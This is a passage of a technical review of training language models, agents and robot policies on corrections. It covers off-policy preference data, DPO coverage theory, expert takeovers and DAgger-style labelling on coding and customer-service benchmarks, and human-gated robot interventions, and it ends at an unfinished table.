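Fresh corrections take time to collect, so developers may want to reuse old ones or borrow those made for another model. Correction data can be off-policy in three ways. First, the reviser may have corrected another model's outputs, which contain that model's mistakes. Second, the student may have changed since it wrote the original outputs. Third, even a fresh correction pair contains text by the reviser that the student might never have written. The distinction between on-policy and off-policy data is not strict. For example, Pan and colleagues count answers from a recent checkpoint of the student as on-policy.

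### Learning from another model's mistakes

At the first step of DPO, every pair has the same weight, even if it corrects a mistake that this student almost never makes. In the shortened restaurant example, the student gives "three" a probability of 30% and "two" 60%. Suppose one step raises the chosen word's score by 1 and lowers the rejected word's by 1. If the pair corrects "two" to "three", the probability of "three" rises to 72% and that of "two" falls to 19%. If the pair instead corrects another model's "nine", which this student gives only 0.01%, "three" rises to 54% and the student still writes "two" 40% of the time. Lowering the score of "nine" barely changes the other probabilities, so the pair works like a demonstration of the right answer.

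*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, tested data generated by another model, though not corrections. Training a 9-billion-parameter model on preference pairs from a 3-billion-parameter one raised its scores by at most 1.7 points, and often not at all. Pairs generated by the larger model itself did clearly better. *CroCo* concludes that the data's origin matters, not its quality, but the smaller model's answers may also have been worse.

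In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) varied which version of a model supplied the training answers. They saved versions after 800 and 4,000 steps of preference training, then used answers from those versions to train the original model, the student. Pairs with one answer from the student generally worked better than pairs from the two later versions. When both answers came from the 4,000-step version, the student barely improved, although those answers were much better than its own. A fresh correction pair resembles the more successful pairs, since it has one answer from the student and one from a better source. No published experiment appears to keep the reviser fixed and vary only whose outputs it corrects.

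### The coverage theorem

A theorem by Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, relates DPO's performance to which answers the data contain. It treats the whole answer as one action. Let $J(\pi)$ be the objective behind DPO, the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference model, and let $\pi^*$ be the policy that maximises it. The *coverage constant* is

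$$C = \max_{\pi,\,x,\,y}\; \frac{\pi(y\,|\,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\,|\,x)}$$

where the maximum is over every policy the student might become, every prompt and every answer. If both answers in each training pair come from the reference model, then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) \;\lesssim\; C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the trained student's implied rewards on answers from the reference model.

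The proof first bounds the left-hand side by an average error in reward differences between an answer from $\pi^*$ and one from the trained student. Training controls this error only on pairs of answers from the reference model. Each answer can be up to $C$ times as common under $\pi^*$ or the student as under the reference model, so a pair can be up to $C^2$ times as common. The average squared error therefore grows by a factor of at most $C^2$, and taking the square root gives $C\sqrt\varepsilon$.

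Suppose a good answer has a probability of 0.0001 under the reference model. The student might learn a policy that always gives that answer, so $C$ is at least $1/0.0001 = 10{,}000$. $\varepsilon$ would have to be about $10^{-10}$ to bring the bound down to 0.1. The large constant reflects how little information the data contain about the good answer. A sample of 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of not containing it, and misjudging that answer's reward by a full point adds only 0.0001 to $\varepsilon$.

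$C$ becomes extremely large for long answers. If the reference model gives each of 500 tokens a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about $10^{-23}$. Taken literally, the bound then guarantees nothing. But models generalise between similar answers, so learning may be much easier than the bound implies. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage by how widely the answers' features vary, which can give a far smaller number.

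Song and colleagues also prove that some such condition is necessary, using a case with three possible answers, one of which the reference model never writes. Suppose it writes the other two equally often and they are equally good, so it is already the ideal policy. A student could write each of them 45% of the time and the third answer 10% of the time, an extreme case of likelihood displacement. Both log-ratios have fallen by the same amount, so the DPO loss hasn't changed, but the divergence from the reference model is infinite and $J$ is minus infinity. A real language model gives every answer some probability, which keeps the divergence finite, but DPO still has little control over answers that rarely appear in the data.

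A partial remedy is to sample new answers from the student without having anyone label them. Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, trains on fixed preference pairs with DPO and uses the new answers to penalise divergence from the reference model. On a summarization task, a 2.8-billion-parameter student had a win rate of 50.5% with HyPO and 44.4% with DPO, and HyPO kept it closer to the reference model. The same penalty would be easy to add when training on old correction pairs. It would limit how far the student moves from the reference model, but would not teach it how to fix new mistakes.

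### What the reviser's answer adds

The theorem's proof also works if the training answers come from another distribution $\mu$, as long as $\mu$ replaces $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the coverage constant and $\varepsilon$ is the error on answers from $\mu$. Suppose half the answers come from the student, which writes the good answer about once in 10,000 attempts, and half from a reviser who writes it 20% of the time. Under $\mu$, that answer has a probability of just over 10%, so its ratio is at most 10 instead of 10,000.

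But $C$ is a maximum over all answers, including bad ones. A student might learn to open with the first line of the reviser's proof, which the old student almost never wrote, and then make a mistake that the reviser almost never makes. If the old student and the reviser each wrote such answers 0.005% of the time and the new student writes them 30% of the time, $C$ is at least 6,000. Even this calculation is optimistic, because the proof of the guarantee assumes that the two answers in a pair are independent, while a correction depends on the answer it corrects.

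### When borrowed answers help

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found that fresh samples matter most when the best answers are unlikely under the reference model. In one test, the reward favoured very short answers, which the model seldom wrote, and training on fresher samples led to shorter answers. In another, the reward favoured answers of average length, and fresher samples made little difference. Developers would want a reviser mainly when good answers are rare, as in the short-answer test. But the models in that test had to find good answers by sampling, so a reviser who supplies them might replace some of the fresh samples.

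A weak student may learn little from its own answers if they are all poor. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice…?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models for two rounds of DPO, using either the student's current answers or other models' answers from UltraFeedback in each round. The same preference model judged all the pairs. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval scores.

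| Answers in round 1 | Answers in round 2 | Llama-3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | – | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Other models' | – | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Student's | – | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Other models' | Other models' | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Other models' | Student's | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Student's | Other models' | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Student's | Student's | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

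Llama-3, already a capable chat model, always gained more from its own answers. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also used Llama-3 as the student, and with DPO it gained more from its own judged answers in their experiments too. Zephyr did best when trained first on other models' answers and then on its own. Phi-2's scores hardly changed, so they provide little evidence either way.

Sun and colleagues think that a weak student first needs varied answers to learn what people prefer, and later needs good ones. To test this, they also trained Zephyr on answers from Llama-3, which were better than the UltraFeedback answers but less varied. In the first round, Llama-3's answers raised Zephyr's score by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for the UltraFeedback answers. In a second round, after a first on UltraFeedback, Llama-3's answers added 8.6 points, more UltraFeedback answers added only 3.0, and Zephyr's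 own answers added 12.5. So even in the second round, good answers from another model did not fully replace Zephyr's own.

One proposed test for when to switch has the preference model compare the student's answers with the borrowed ones. If the student wins more than half the time, it should train on its own answers. Before training, Llama-3 won 62% of these comparisons and Zephyr won 40%. Zephyr's win rate rose to 66% after a round of training on other models' answers. The rule failed once, when Zephyr had trained on its own answers first. Zephyr then won 58% of the comparisons but still gained more from the borrowed answers.

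None of these pairs were corrections. A correction pair already includes a better answer from someone else, so there is much less reason to use another model's outputs. Corrections of those outputs are most likely to be useful early on, when the student's own attempts are too poor for a reviser to repair.

### One batch or repeated rounds

When the whole answer is one action, repeated rounds are not needed to cover the prompts, but they can still improve coverage of the *answers*. Kim and colleagues analyse a student that writes two answers to each prompt, has a judge compare them, trains with DPO and repeats. After one batch, the student is closer to the ideal policy, so its next answers include more of those that matter. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, the number of comparisons needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ is

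$$\text{fixed data: } \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{repeated rounds: } \max\!\left(C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon},\; \frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

In these formulas, $C$ is the feature-based coverage, $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the student's parameters and the ideal ones, and $R$ is an upper bound on that distance at the start. With $C = 10{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, fixed data can require 100 million comparisons in the worst case, while repeated rounds need about 250,000.

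The first batch still needs about $C$ comparisons because it comes from the untrained student. Kim and colleagues avoid this by drawing half of each batch from the current student and half from a fixed distribution chosen to cover all the features. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of comparisons no longer depends on $C$. This gives some theoretical support for combining fixed, varied data with fresh samples, as some agent methods do when they mix expert runs with corrections. However, the theory assumes a simple class of policies with known features.

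Two studies measured the benefit of fresh answers using 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Kim and colleagues compared three passes over one batch of answers with three rounds of new answers. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how many training steps they ran before switching to the current student to generate answers.

| Study | Test | Before training | One fixed batch | Fresh answers |
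| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and colleagues | AlpacaEval | 32.0 | 41.3 | 45.4 (three rounds) |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | AlpacaEval | 27.3 | 53.2 | 81.6 (every 10 steps), 83.1 (every step) |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Math500, a set of maths problems | 47.4 | 53.7 | 58.9 (every 100 steps), 57.2 (every 10), 58.7 (every step) |

In maths, refreshing every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing at every step. In chat, training became unstable when refreshing every 100 steps, possibly because the student went through all 1,000 prompts every 32 steps. The large AlpacaEval gains may partly reflect the reward model's preference for long answers. Training only on chat lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0.

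Lanchantin and colleagues found no benefit from adding a supervised term on the chosen answers, because the probability of those answers didn't fall much during training. The student had generated the chosen answers itself, so the finding may not hold for answers written by a reviser.

Fresh rounds also bring more data. Kim and colleagues' three rounds used three times as many labelled pairs as the single batch, which could explain some of the difference. Tang and colleagues separated the effect of fresh answers from the effect of more data by recording every pair from a run with fresh answers, shuffling them, and training a new student on them. On three of four datasets, this student did little better than one trained on the original fixed data, although it had seen the same pairs as the successful student trained on fresh answers. Shuffling hurt performance only when it was extensive.

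Shuffling doesn't change which answers are in the data, so coverage can't be the whole explanation. The loss matters too. Tang and colleagues had used a contrastive loss similar to DPO's. When they switched to supervised training on the better answer in each pair, the shuffled data worked about as well as fresh answers.

Stale data cause a different problem in reinforcement learning, where many methods reweight each old answer by how much more likely it has become. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the answer's weight is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) shows that a few such answers can dominate training, and that making smaller updates when this happens keeps training stable with answers up to 128 steps old. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple off-policy method matched or beat GRPO, a standard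 on-policy method, on maths and programming. So models can learn from quite stale data if the algorithm is suitable.

DPO has no such weights, and a correction has little effect on its gradient once the student has learned it. With $\beta = 0.1$, if the rejected answer's log-probability has fallen by 30 and the chosen answer's has not changed, the pair's weight in the gradient drops from 0.5 to about 0.05. These old corrections do little harm, but they don't address the student's new mistakes.

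The best evidence on repeated rounds of actual corrections is still Yakovleva and colleagues' experiment, which did not use a preference loss. Fresh corrections helped on the instructions used in training but did worse than the fixed batch on new kinds of instructions. Each extra round also costs more with a reviser than in the studies above, where a reward model or an answer checker labelled the new pairs automatically.

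## Do corrections partway through a task help language-model agents?

Fresh corrections should matter most for agents, because each turn changes the files, web pages or messages that the agent sees next, so its errors can compound. In most published tests, agents improved after training on corrections, and on software tasks they scored a few points higher than agents that imitated an expert's complete runs. But nearly all of these tests used supervised losses. *Better than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2024) appears to be the only paper to have trained a student on the same expert's corrections with both a supervised loss and DPO, and the supervised loss did far better.

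The two studies closest to DAgger both used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from software projects on GitHub. The agent explores and edits the code over dozens of turns, and an issue counts as solved if the edited code passes tests that the agent cannot see.

### The expert takes over partway through

Lauffer and colleagues call their method *on-policy expert corrections*. It has five steps:

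1. Pick a turn between 0 and 30 at random.
2. Let the student work on the task until that turn.
3. Hand the whole history to the expert, which finishes the task. The history is reformatted to suit the expert, but nothing in it reveals that another model wrote the earlier turns.
4. Keep the run only if the final code passes the tests.
5. Train the student with cross-entropy on the expert's turns. The student's own turns stay in the context but are *masked*, so they add nothing to the loss.

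The researchers also discard runs that repeat the same action three times in a row or read files 20 or more times in a row.

Their larger student had 32 billion parameters and had already trained on 2,000 complete runs by the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows how further training changed its score.

| Further training | Tasks solved (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 31.2 |
| 2,000 expert runs | 34.4 |
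| 3,000 expert runs | 36.0 |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 expert runs | 39.0 |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 expert runs | 40.0 |

The even mixture beat 3,000 expert runs by 15 tasks out of 500, with about a third less data. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance could account for some of the difference. A 7-billion-parameter student also gained more from corrected runs than from expert runs. The comparison depends on using the same evaluation setup throughout. Another 32-billion-parameter model, trained only on about 5,000 expert runs, scored 40.2% according to its developers but 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues tested it.

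Without masking, the larger student also trained on its own turns and solved only 31.8% of tasks, losing nearly all the benefit. Masking made no difference to the smaller student. The repetition filter mattered for both, although it removed only 3.6% of the larger student's runs and 8.5% of the smaller one's. Without it, the larger student solved 36.4% of tasks. The smaller student fell to 11% on SWE-bench Lite, an easier-to-run set of tasks, below the 13.3% it had scored before this training. The removed runs had all passed the tests, so a successful run can still contain turns that a student shouldn't imitate.

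Lauffer and colleagues also conclude that students learn more from later takeovers. They grouped corrected runs by the turn at which the expert took over, and for each group trained a student on 372 of its runs plus 372 expert runs. The scores were 31.0% for takeovers at turns 0–6, 32.4% for turns 7–15 and 32.6% for turns 16–30. This is weak evidence, because the highest and lowest scores differ by only eight tasks. The groups also contain different tasks. A run is discarded if the student finishes before the expert is due to take over, so late takeovers come from tasks that the student worked on for longer.

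There is clearer evidence that the student's histories drift away from the expert's. The drift described earlier was fastest between turns 10 and 30, while two samples of the expert's runs stayed very close to each other throughout. But the researchers didn't repeat the measurement on students trained with corrections, so it doesn't show whether corrections reduce the drift.

Corrections also didn't make the student noticeably better at escaping loops than expert runs did. According to GPT-5's classification of the failures, the original student got stuck in a loop without submitting anything on about 40 tasks. This fell to about 28 after training on 3,000 expert runs and about 29 after training on the best mixture.

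### Why DAgger's guarantee does not apply

Lauffer and colleagues don't claim DAgger's guarantee, because the training states are only partly the student's own. Suppose the student takes 15 turns and the expert takes the next 20. Only the first expert turn labels a state the student reached by itself. The other 19 follow at least one expert turn, so they show how to continue a recovery that the student might never have started.

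The student's part of each run also becomes out of date as training changes the student. The researchers point out that collecting new rounds of data could solve this, but they trained on a fixed dataset.

Keeping only successful runs creates a further gap from DAgger's guarantee. About 62% of the runs in the main collection passed the tests, and the rest probably include many of the states that were hardest to recover from, which DAgger's bound also counts. The filter is still useful in practice, but it would be less so if the expert supplied a single action and the student carried on, as in DAgger, because a failed test at the end would then be weak evidence about whether that action was good.

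### The expert labels every turn

Li and colleagues stay closer to DAgger, since their expert labels every turn, including those that the student takes. The student trains on all these labels with cross-entropy. They tested two ways of deciding who acts:

- In the *DAgger-style* scheme, a random draw before each turn decides whether the expert or the student acts. The expert's probability of acting was 1 in the first round, 0.8 in the second and 0.6 in the remaining three.
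- In the *AggreVaTe-style* scheme, the student acts alone for a random number of turns, up to 40, and the expert finishes the run. Long student stretches become more common in later rounds.

The second scheme resembles Lauffer and colleagues' method, except that the expert also labels the student's part of the run. Li and colleagues borrow the expert takeover from Ross and Bagnell's AggreVaTe but leave out much of the rest, and they give every expert label the same weight. In AggreVaTe, the student acts up to a random step and tries an action, and then the expert takes over. The cost of the rest of the run estimates $Q$, the quantity that defines recoverability, and the student learns to choose actions for which this cost is low. Deleting an important file would therefore count for much more than an unnecessary search.

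One of their baselines is a version of on-policy distillation in which the expert scores each token of the student's own runs. For a token $a$ that the student writes after text $s$, the score is

$$\log \pi^*(a\,|\,s) - \log \pi_\theta(a\,|\,s)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert and $\pi_\theta$ the student. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the expert gives it 5%, the score is $\log 0.1 \approx -2.3$. The average score is minus the *reverse KL divergence*, a measure of how far the student is from the expert on text the student writes, so raising the score brings the two closer. Unlike DAgger, this version of distillation never names a better action. It also needs the expert's token probabilities, so it cannot use a model that returns only text.

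The students had 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the expert had 30 billion. The baselines also included GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task, and fine-tuning on the expert's successful runs. The table gives scores on 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks (the other 34 would not run) and on 100 tasks held out from the training collection.

| Training | 4B, Verified (%) | 8B, Verified (%) | 4B, held out (%) | 8B, held out (%) |
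| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 | 5 | 2 |
| GRPO | 11.6 | 8.2 | 8 | 4 |
| Fine-tuning on expert runs | 22.9 | 23.4 | 15 | 12 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 | 16 | 16 |
| AggreVaTe-style | 24.5 | 27.3 | 16 | 17 |
| DAgger-style | 27.3 | 29.8 | 17 | 19 |

The DAgger-style scheme did best with both students, beating distillation on SWE-bench Verified by 3.9 and 3.6 points, or about 17 tasks each time. GRPO had only 293 training tasks, compared with 2,338 for the other methods, so its poor scores are weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. Fine-tuning also had less data, with 684 runs against up to 2,560 for the DAgger-style scheme. But when Li and colleagues matched the number of training examples, the 4B student still did better with DAgger-style training. On a 100-task subset, DAgger-style training reached 26%, while fine-tuning peaked at 20%.

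In the same comparison, distillation with 3,000 examples reached 13% on the subset, while DAgger-style training reached 20%. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the weak student's early runs, which often failed before reaching any state where the expert's scores were of much use.

They also measured the reverse KL divergence on the student's own runs, which is the closest measurement in either study to the error $\varepsilon$ in DAgger's bound. With fine-tuning on expert runs, it fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. With both mixed schemes, it stayed near 0.10. The later training on expert runs made the student match the expert less well in the states it reached by itself, as the theory of compounding error would suggest.

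Still, this setup differs somewhat from the version of DAgger that the theorem covers. The expert's share of turns never fell below 60%, so the chance that the student took any given five turns in a row was at most about 1%. When the student works alone, it takes every turn. The AggreVaTe-style scheme does include long stretches of student turns, yet it scored lower. For weak students, some expert help during the run may matter more than exactly matching the states they will later face.

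Both studies trained small models that solve at most 40% of these tasks, far fewer than the best current agents do. A stronger student would make fewer mistakes for an expert to correct, and the developer of a leading model may have no stronger expert to ask.

### Expert runs are sometimes better and sometimes much worse

On other tasks, the choice between corrections and expert runs can make a bigger difference. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had an expert review every turn of the student's runs and replace the wrong ones. The tasks were customer service for an airline and a shop, from the benchmark τ²-bench, and buying products in WebShop, a simulated online store. The expert was Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, which could see information such as the reference solution.

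They also tested a method that leaves the mistake in the history, adds a message saying the action was wrong, and trains the student to write the expert's critique and then the corrected action. The table shows success rates for the three smaller students.

| Task | Student | No training (%) | Expert runs (%) | Corrected actions (%) | Critiques and corrected actions (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
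| Customer service | Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 50.4 | 35.9 | 46.6 |
| Customer service | Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 53.8 | 49.7 | 52.1 |
| Customer service | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 53.3 | 52.1 | 60.3 |
| WebShop | Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 19.1 | 54.6 | 65.3 |
| WebShop | Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 | 16.4 | 59.2 | 62.6 |
| WebShop | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3 | 15.0 | 31.6 | 58.9 |

In customer service, all three students did worse when trained on corrected actions, the DAgger-like labels, than when trained on expert runs. In WebShop, every student did worse after training on expert runs than before. The students kept searching until they ran out of turns and never bought anything. Zeng and colleagues think the students copied how the expert explores without learning when it stops.

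Combining expert runs with critiques gave the two Gemma students their best customer-service scores (53.7% and 60.1%) but lowered Nemotron's score from 60.3% to 56.0%. Mixing in expert runs had also helped Lauffer and colleagues' students.

Training on critiques without the corrected actions beat training on corrected actions alone in every setting. DAgger's theory doesn't explain this. The student learns to write critiques after a message it never receives when it works alone, so the critiques are not labels for states it will face.

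A second round of fresh student runs improved all four students in WebShop, by 5.3 points on average. In customer service, it helped the two smallest Gemma students but lowered the scores of the other two. One of those two was the 31B model, which was correcting itself and fell from 69.4% to 65.4%.

Developers have also used such corrections outside these experiments. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that operates devices through their screens. A teacher model scores each of the agent's steps and takes over after an error, and the process repeats as the agent's errors change. In *Motif 3* (2026), the developers of a language model looked for decisions that a preliminary model often got wrong and added corrected actions to the supervised data. They then trained the final model from an earlier checkpoint, so the corrected mistakes came from a different policy than the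 one being trained.

### Experts who know too much

Students' success rates were 7.5 points lower on average when Zeng and colleagues' expert could not see the hidden task information. But an expert that sees this information can also give corrections that no student could have thought of at the time, which is the hindsight problem in the earlier settings-file example.

Choudhury and Sodhi tested corrections in ALFWorld, a text game about finding and using household objects, with Llama-3-8B as the student and GPT-4o as the expert. GPT-4o had the locations of all the objects, which were hidden from the student, and was instructed not to reveal them when it corrected the student's turns in failed games. One round of corrections raised the student's success rate on unfamiliar games from 65.7% to 91.0%. GPT-4o itself succeeded 65.7% of the time when it played without the hidden information.

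They then compared five versions of the prompt, each encouraging the expert to use more of the information it had than the last. After one round, the student's success rate was 73% with the most restrained expert, 91% with the middle one and 5% with the least restrained. The middle expert might explain that kettles are often found on stove burners, a rule the student can apply in a new house. The least restrained expert used the kettle's location without giving such a rule, so the student had to guess in later games.

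Over further rounds with the standard prompt, the success rate fell to 83.6% and then rose to 91.8%. This fits DAgger's guarantee, which covers only the best round.

### Preference pairs at a single turn

Turn-level preference pairs often come from comparing a successful run with a failed one, without a reviser. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training agents, recommends finding two attempts that reached the same web page and then acted differently. For example, if the goal calls for high priority, setting a form's priority field to "High" becomes the chosen action and setting it to "Low" becomes the rejected one. A pair made from two complete runs would also penalise every harmless step in the failed run.

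Horst and colleagues tested both kinds of pair on games played through dialogue, such as describing a word without using certain other words. They first fine-tuned Llama models on successful games and then applied DPO. The scores below, for the games used in training and for new ones, combine how often a model followed the rules with how well it played.

| Training | 8B, trained games | 8B, new games | 70B, trained games | 70B, new games |
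| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.4 | 24.6 | 37.2 | 47.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 40.1 | 22.5 | 53.6 | 54.4 |
| Then DPO on whole dialogues | 32.3 | 19.5 | 36.9 | 45.5 |
| Then DPO on single turns | 33.3 | 21.0 | 38.7 | 50.7 |

Training on turn-level pairs worked slightly better than training on whole dialogues, though the turn-level dataset was more than eight times as large. Both undid some of the benefit of fine-tuning. The games came from an archive of play by many models, so neither the histories nor the rejected turns came from the student. The researchers also treated every turn of a successful game as good.

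That assumption can fail badly. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) describes preference pairs taken from the point where a better and a worse customer-service run split. The benchmark's answer key showed that many pairs were misleading, because the better run had already gone wrong before the split or the rejected action was actually correct. A filter for these cases removed 57% of the retail pairs and 12–26% in three other areas. DPO was fragile even with filtering. Of three training settings the paper describes in detail, one improved results in three areas, one lowered the banking score to 0.01, and one made the agent lose much of its ability in airline and retail tasks.

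Chen and Yuille had more success with their pairs of single actions from expert runs. On simulated retail service, their 9-billion-parameter student scored 41.4%, about twice the 20.9% of a method that applies DPO to whole runs. The whole-run method's scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points across three training runs. The gap between the two methods was only 6 to 7 points with the smaller students.

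*EvoCUA* (2026), which trains agents to use a computer, adds pairs that show what to do *after* a mistake, which none of the earlier pairs do. One kind of pair corrects the wrong action in a failed run. Another starts from the screen that the wrong action led to. In the preferred response the agent reflects on what happened, and in the rejected one it carries on blindly. DAgger would also label the state shown on that screen.

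### The same corrections under two losses

Choudhury and Sodhi compared losses on turn-level pairs from the student's own games, so the states met DAgger's condition. They trained the same initial student for one round with each loss. One loss, KTO, scores chosen and rejected outputs separately. They set its weight on rejected turns to zero, so the student learned only from the corrections.

| Loss | Games like those in training (%) | Unfamiliar games (%) |
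| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 68.6 | 65.7 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 74.3 | 71.6 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.01$ | 74.3 | 70.9 |
| KTO without rejected turns | 87.1 | 88.1 |
| Supervised loss | 96.4 | 91.0 |

The comparison between DPO and the supervised loss isn't fair, because the supervised run used a learning rate 60 times higher and also included the student's original training data. DPO may have changed the student too little. KTO is a better comparison because it used the same learning rate as DPO, and it still scored 13 to 17 points higher than DPO. This suggests that the contrast with the student's own turn hurt here, or at least that DPO made poor use of the corrections.

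Chen and Yuille's ablations suggest that adding DPO to supervised training helps if the DPO loss keeps a supervised term. On a tool-use benchmark, their 2-billion-parameter student scored 83.4% with supervised training alone and 90.9% when they added DPO with this term. Without the term, it scored 72.5%, below supervised training alone. A student from another model family showed the same order (72.4%, 76.5% and 62.5%). Without any supervised training before DPO, both students scored zero because their outputs were no longer valid tool calls.

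*Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a related result for whole runs, using preference pairs that rank an edited run above the original when both reach the same answer. Starting DPO from a model fine-tuned on the original runs made the agent much more efficient to use, but training diverged with one type of edit. Accuracy held up better when DPO started from a model fine-tuned on the edited runs.

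Choudhury and Sodhi nevertheless say that DPO can replace supervised training in DAgger's loop. They argue that DPO keeps each new student close to the previous one and is therefore equivalent to online mirror descent, a known no-regret method. But their theorem assumes a no-regret update and does not prove that DPO is one. The theorem also defines error as the difference between the student's and the expert's action probabilities, and the DPO loss can fall while that difference stays large. A better test would train students with each loss on the same data, tune the learning rate separately for each loss, and then measure each trained student's disagreement with the expert on its own new runs. No published study appears to have done this.

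## What do robot intervention studies show about the quality of corrections?

Researchers have trained robot policies on human corrections for years, often on real hardware. Their experiments show that a correction can rescue the robot and still be poor training data. In some tests, success rates changed by 10 to 45 percentage points when researchers varied how the person took control or how much weight training gave to each part of the run.

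### Who decides when to take over

DAgger requires an expert to label every state the student reaches with the right action, which is hard for a person controlling a robot. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, point out that a 30-second task with 20 decisions per second produces 600 states to label. Labelling during the run is also awkward because a driver, for example, can't feel whether their steering is right if it doesn't move the car.

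*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets the person decide when to intervene. The student drives until the person judges the situation unsafe. The person then takes the wheel, brings the car back to safety and returns control. The method adds only the person's actions during these interventions to the training data. This approach, *human-gated DAgger*, became the usual baseline for later work.

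Kelly and colleagues tested human-gated DAgger on weaving between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Each method started with 10,000 labels from a human driver and collected about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, ordinary DAgger, which used a weighted coin toss at every step to decide whether the driver or the student controlled the car, became unstable in later rounds. The researchers suspect that the driver felt the switching as a lag in the controls and steered worse. They also tested each method over about a kilometre in a real car with simulated obstacles. The behaviour-cloning student collided once and left the road six times, the DAgger student collided once and left the road once, and the human-gated student did neither. The researchers warn that this is too little driving to be conclusive.

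DAgger's bound depends on the student's average error over all the states it reaches, but with human gating, only the states during interventions get labels. Everywhere else, we have to assume that the student's action was good enough because the person didn't intervene. The student also reaches only the first state of each intervention by itself, as with Lauffer and colleagues' expert takeovers in coding tasks.

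The person also has to keep watching, whereas in *robot-gated* methods the robot signals when it needs help. Kelly and colleagues took a step towards this by training several networks and using how much the networks disagreed when the driver intervened to set a risk threshold. In simulation, a student that started in states above the threshold had 7.5 collisions per kilometre, compared with 0.6 for one that started below it.

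*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) trains a model to predict when a person would intervene. In simulated driving and grid-world tasks, this method needed fewer interventions than human-gated and earlier robot-gated methods, but the experiments had no human participants. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) requests a takeover based on a general-purpose model's estimates of task progress, to avoid training a new failure detector for every task.

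Asking at the right time can also help the person. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a navigating robot to request help only when past experience suggested it would be useful. In missions with human partners, this reduced unnecessary alerts and supported novices without making experts perform worse. But a request that helps the mission may not produce the most useful training data.

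### What a late correction leaves out

If a robot veers off its path and a person takes over just before it hits a tree, the robot learns how to avoid the tree but not how to stay on the path. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) use this example in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* to explain why timing matters. In their model, each action has a cost, and the expert intervenes when the total cost over a recent window of steps exceeds a threshold. If a drifting car adds 1 unit of cost per step, an attentive expert with a threshold of 5 takes over at the sixth step, and a distracted expert with a threshold of 20 takes over at the twenty-first. The distracted expert's data have no labels for the first 20 steps of the drift, when a small turn of the wheel would have been enough.

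In simulated driving and humanoid-control tasks, Zhu and colleagues found that late interventions were less effective overall because they taught the student less about avoiding errors, although the delay might have helped by showing it a wider range of states. They addressed this by learning a cost function from where interventions happened and roughly how late they were, then training the student to avoid high-cost actions even in states without expert labels. This led to fewer crashes than methods that ignored the delay.

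The thresholds simulated inattention, but real delays also occurred when a human expert supervised the student. Sometimes the expert failed to react in time, and sometimes the expert saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the student would recover. Some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash. Trust could make these delays worse, since an expert has less reason to step in early when the student is better.

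### When the correction itself is poor

A safety driver who slams on the brakes has noticed a real problem, but hard braking may be a bad action for the student to copy. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the fact that the expert intervened as the training signal. The step just before an intervention gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0. The student learns to avoid interventions through reinforcement learning, which looks for actions that lead to more reward over time. The expert's actions stay in the data, but the student isn't trained to copy them.

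The main tests used simulated experts of varying skill. An expert intervened about 95% of the time when its action scored better than the student's by some margin under a separate value function, and about 5% of the time otherwise. The table shows results for the strongest and weakest expert on each task. A score of 100 equals that of a reference expert. The last column gives the best of four DAgger-type methods.

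| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF | RLIF with randomly timed interventions | Best DAgger-type method |
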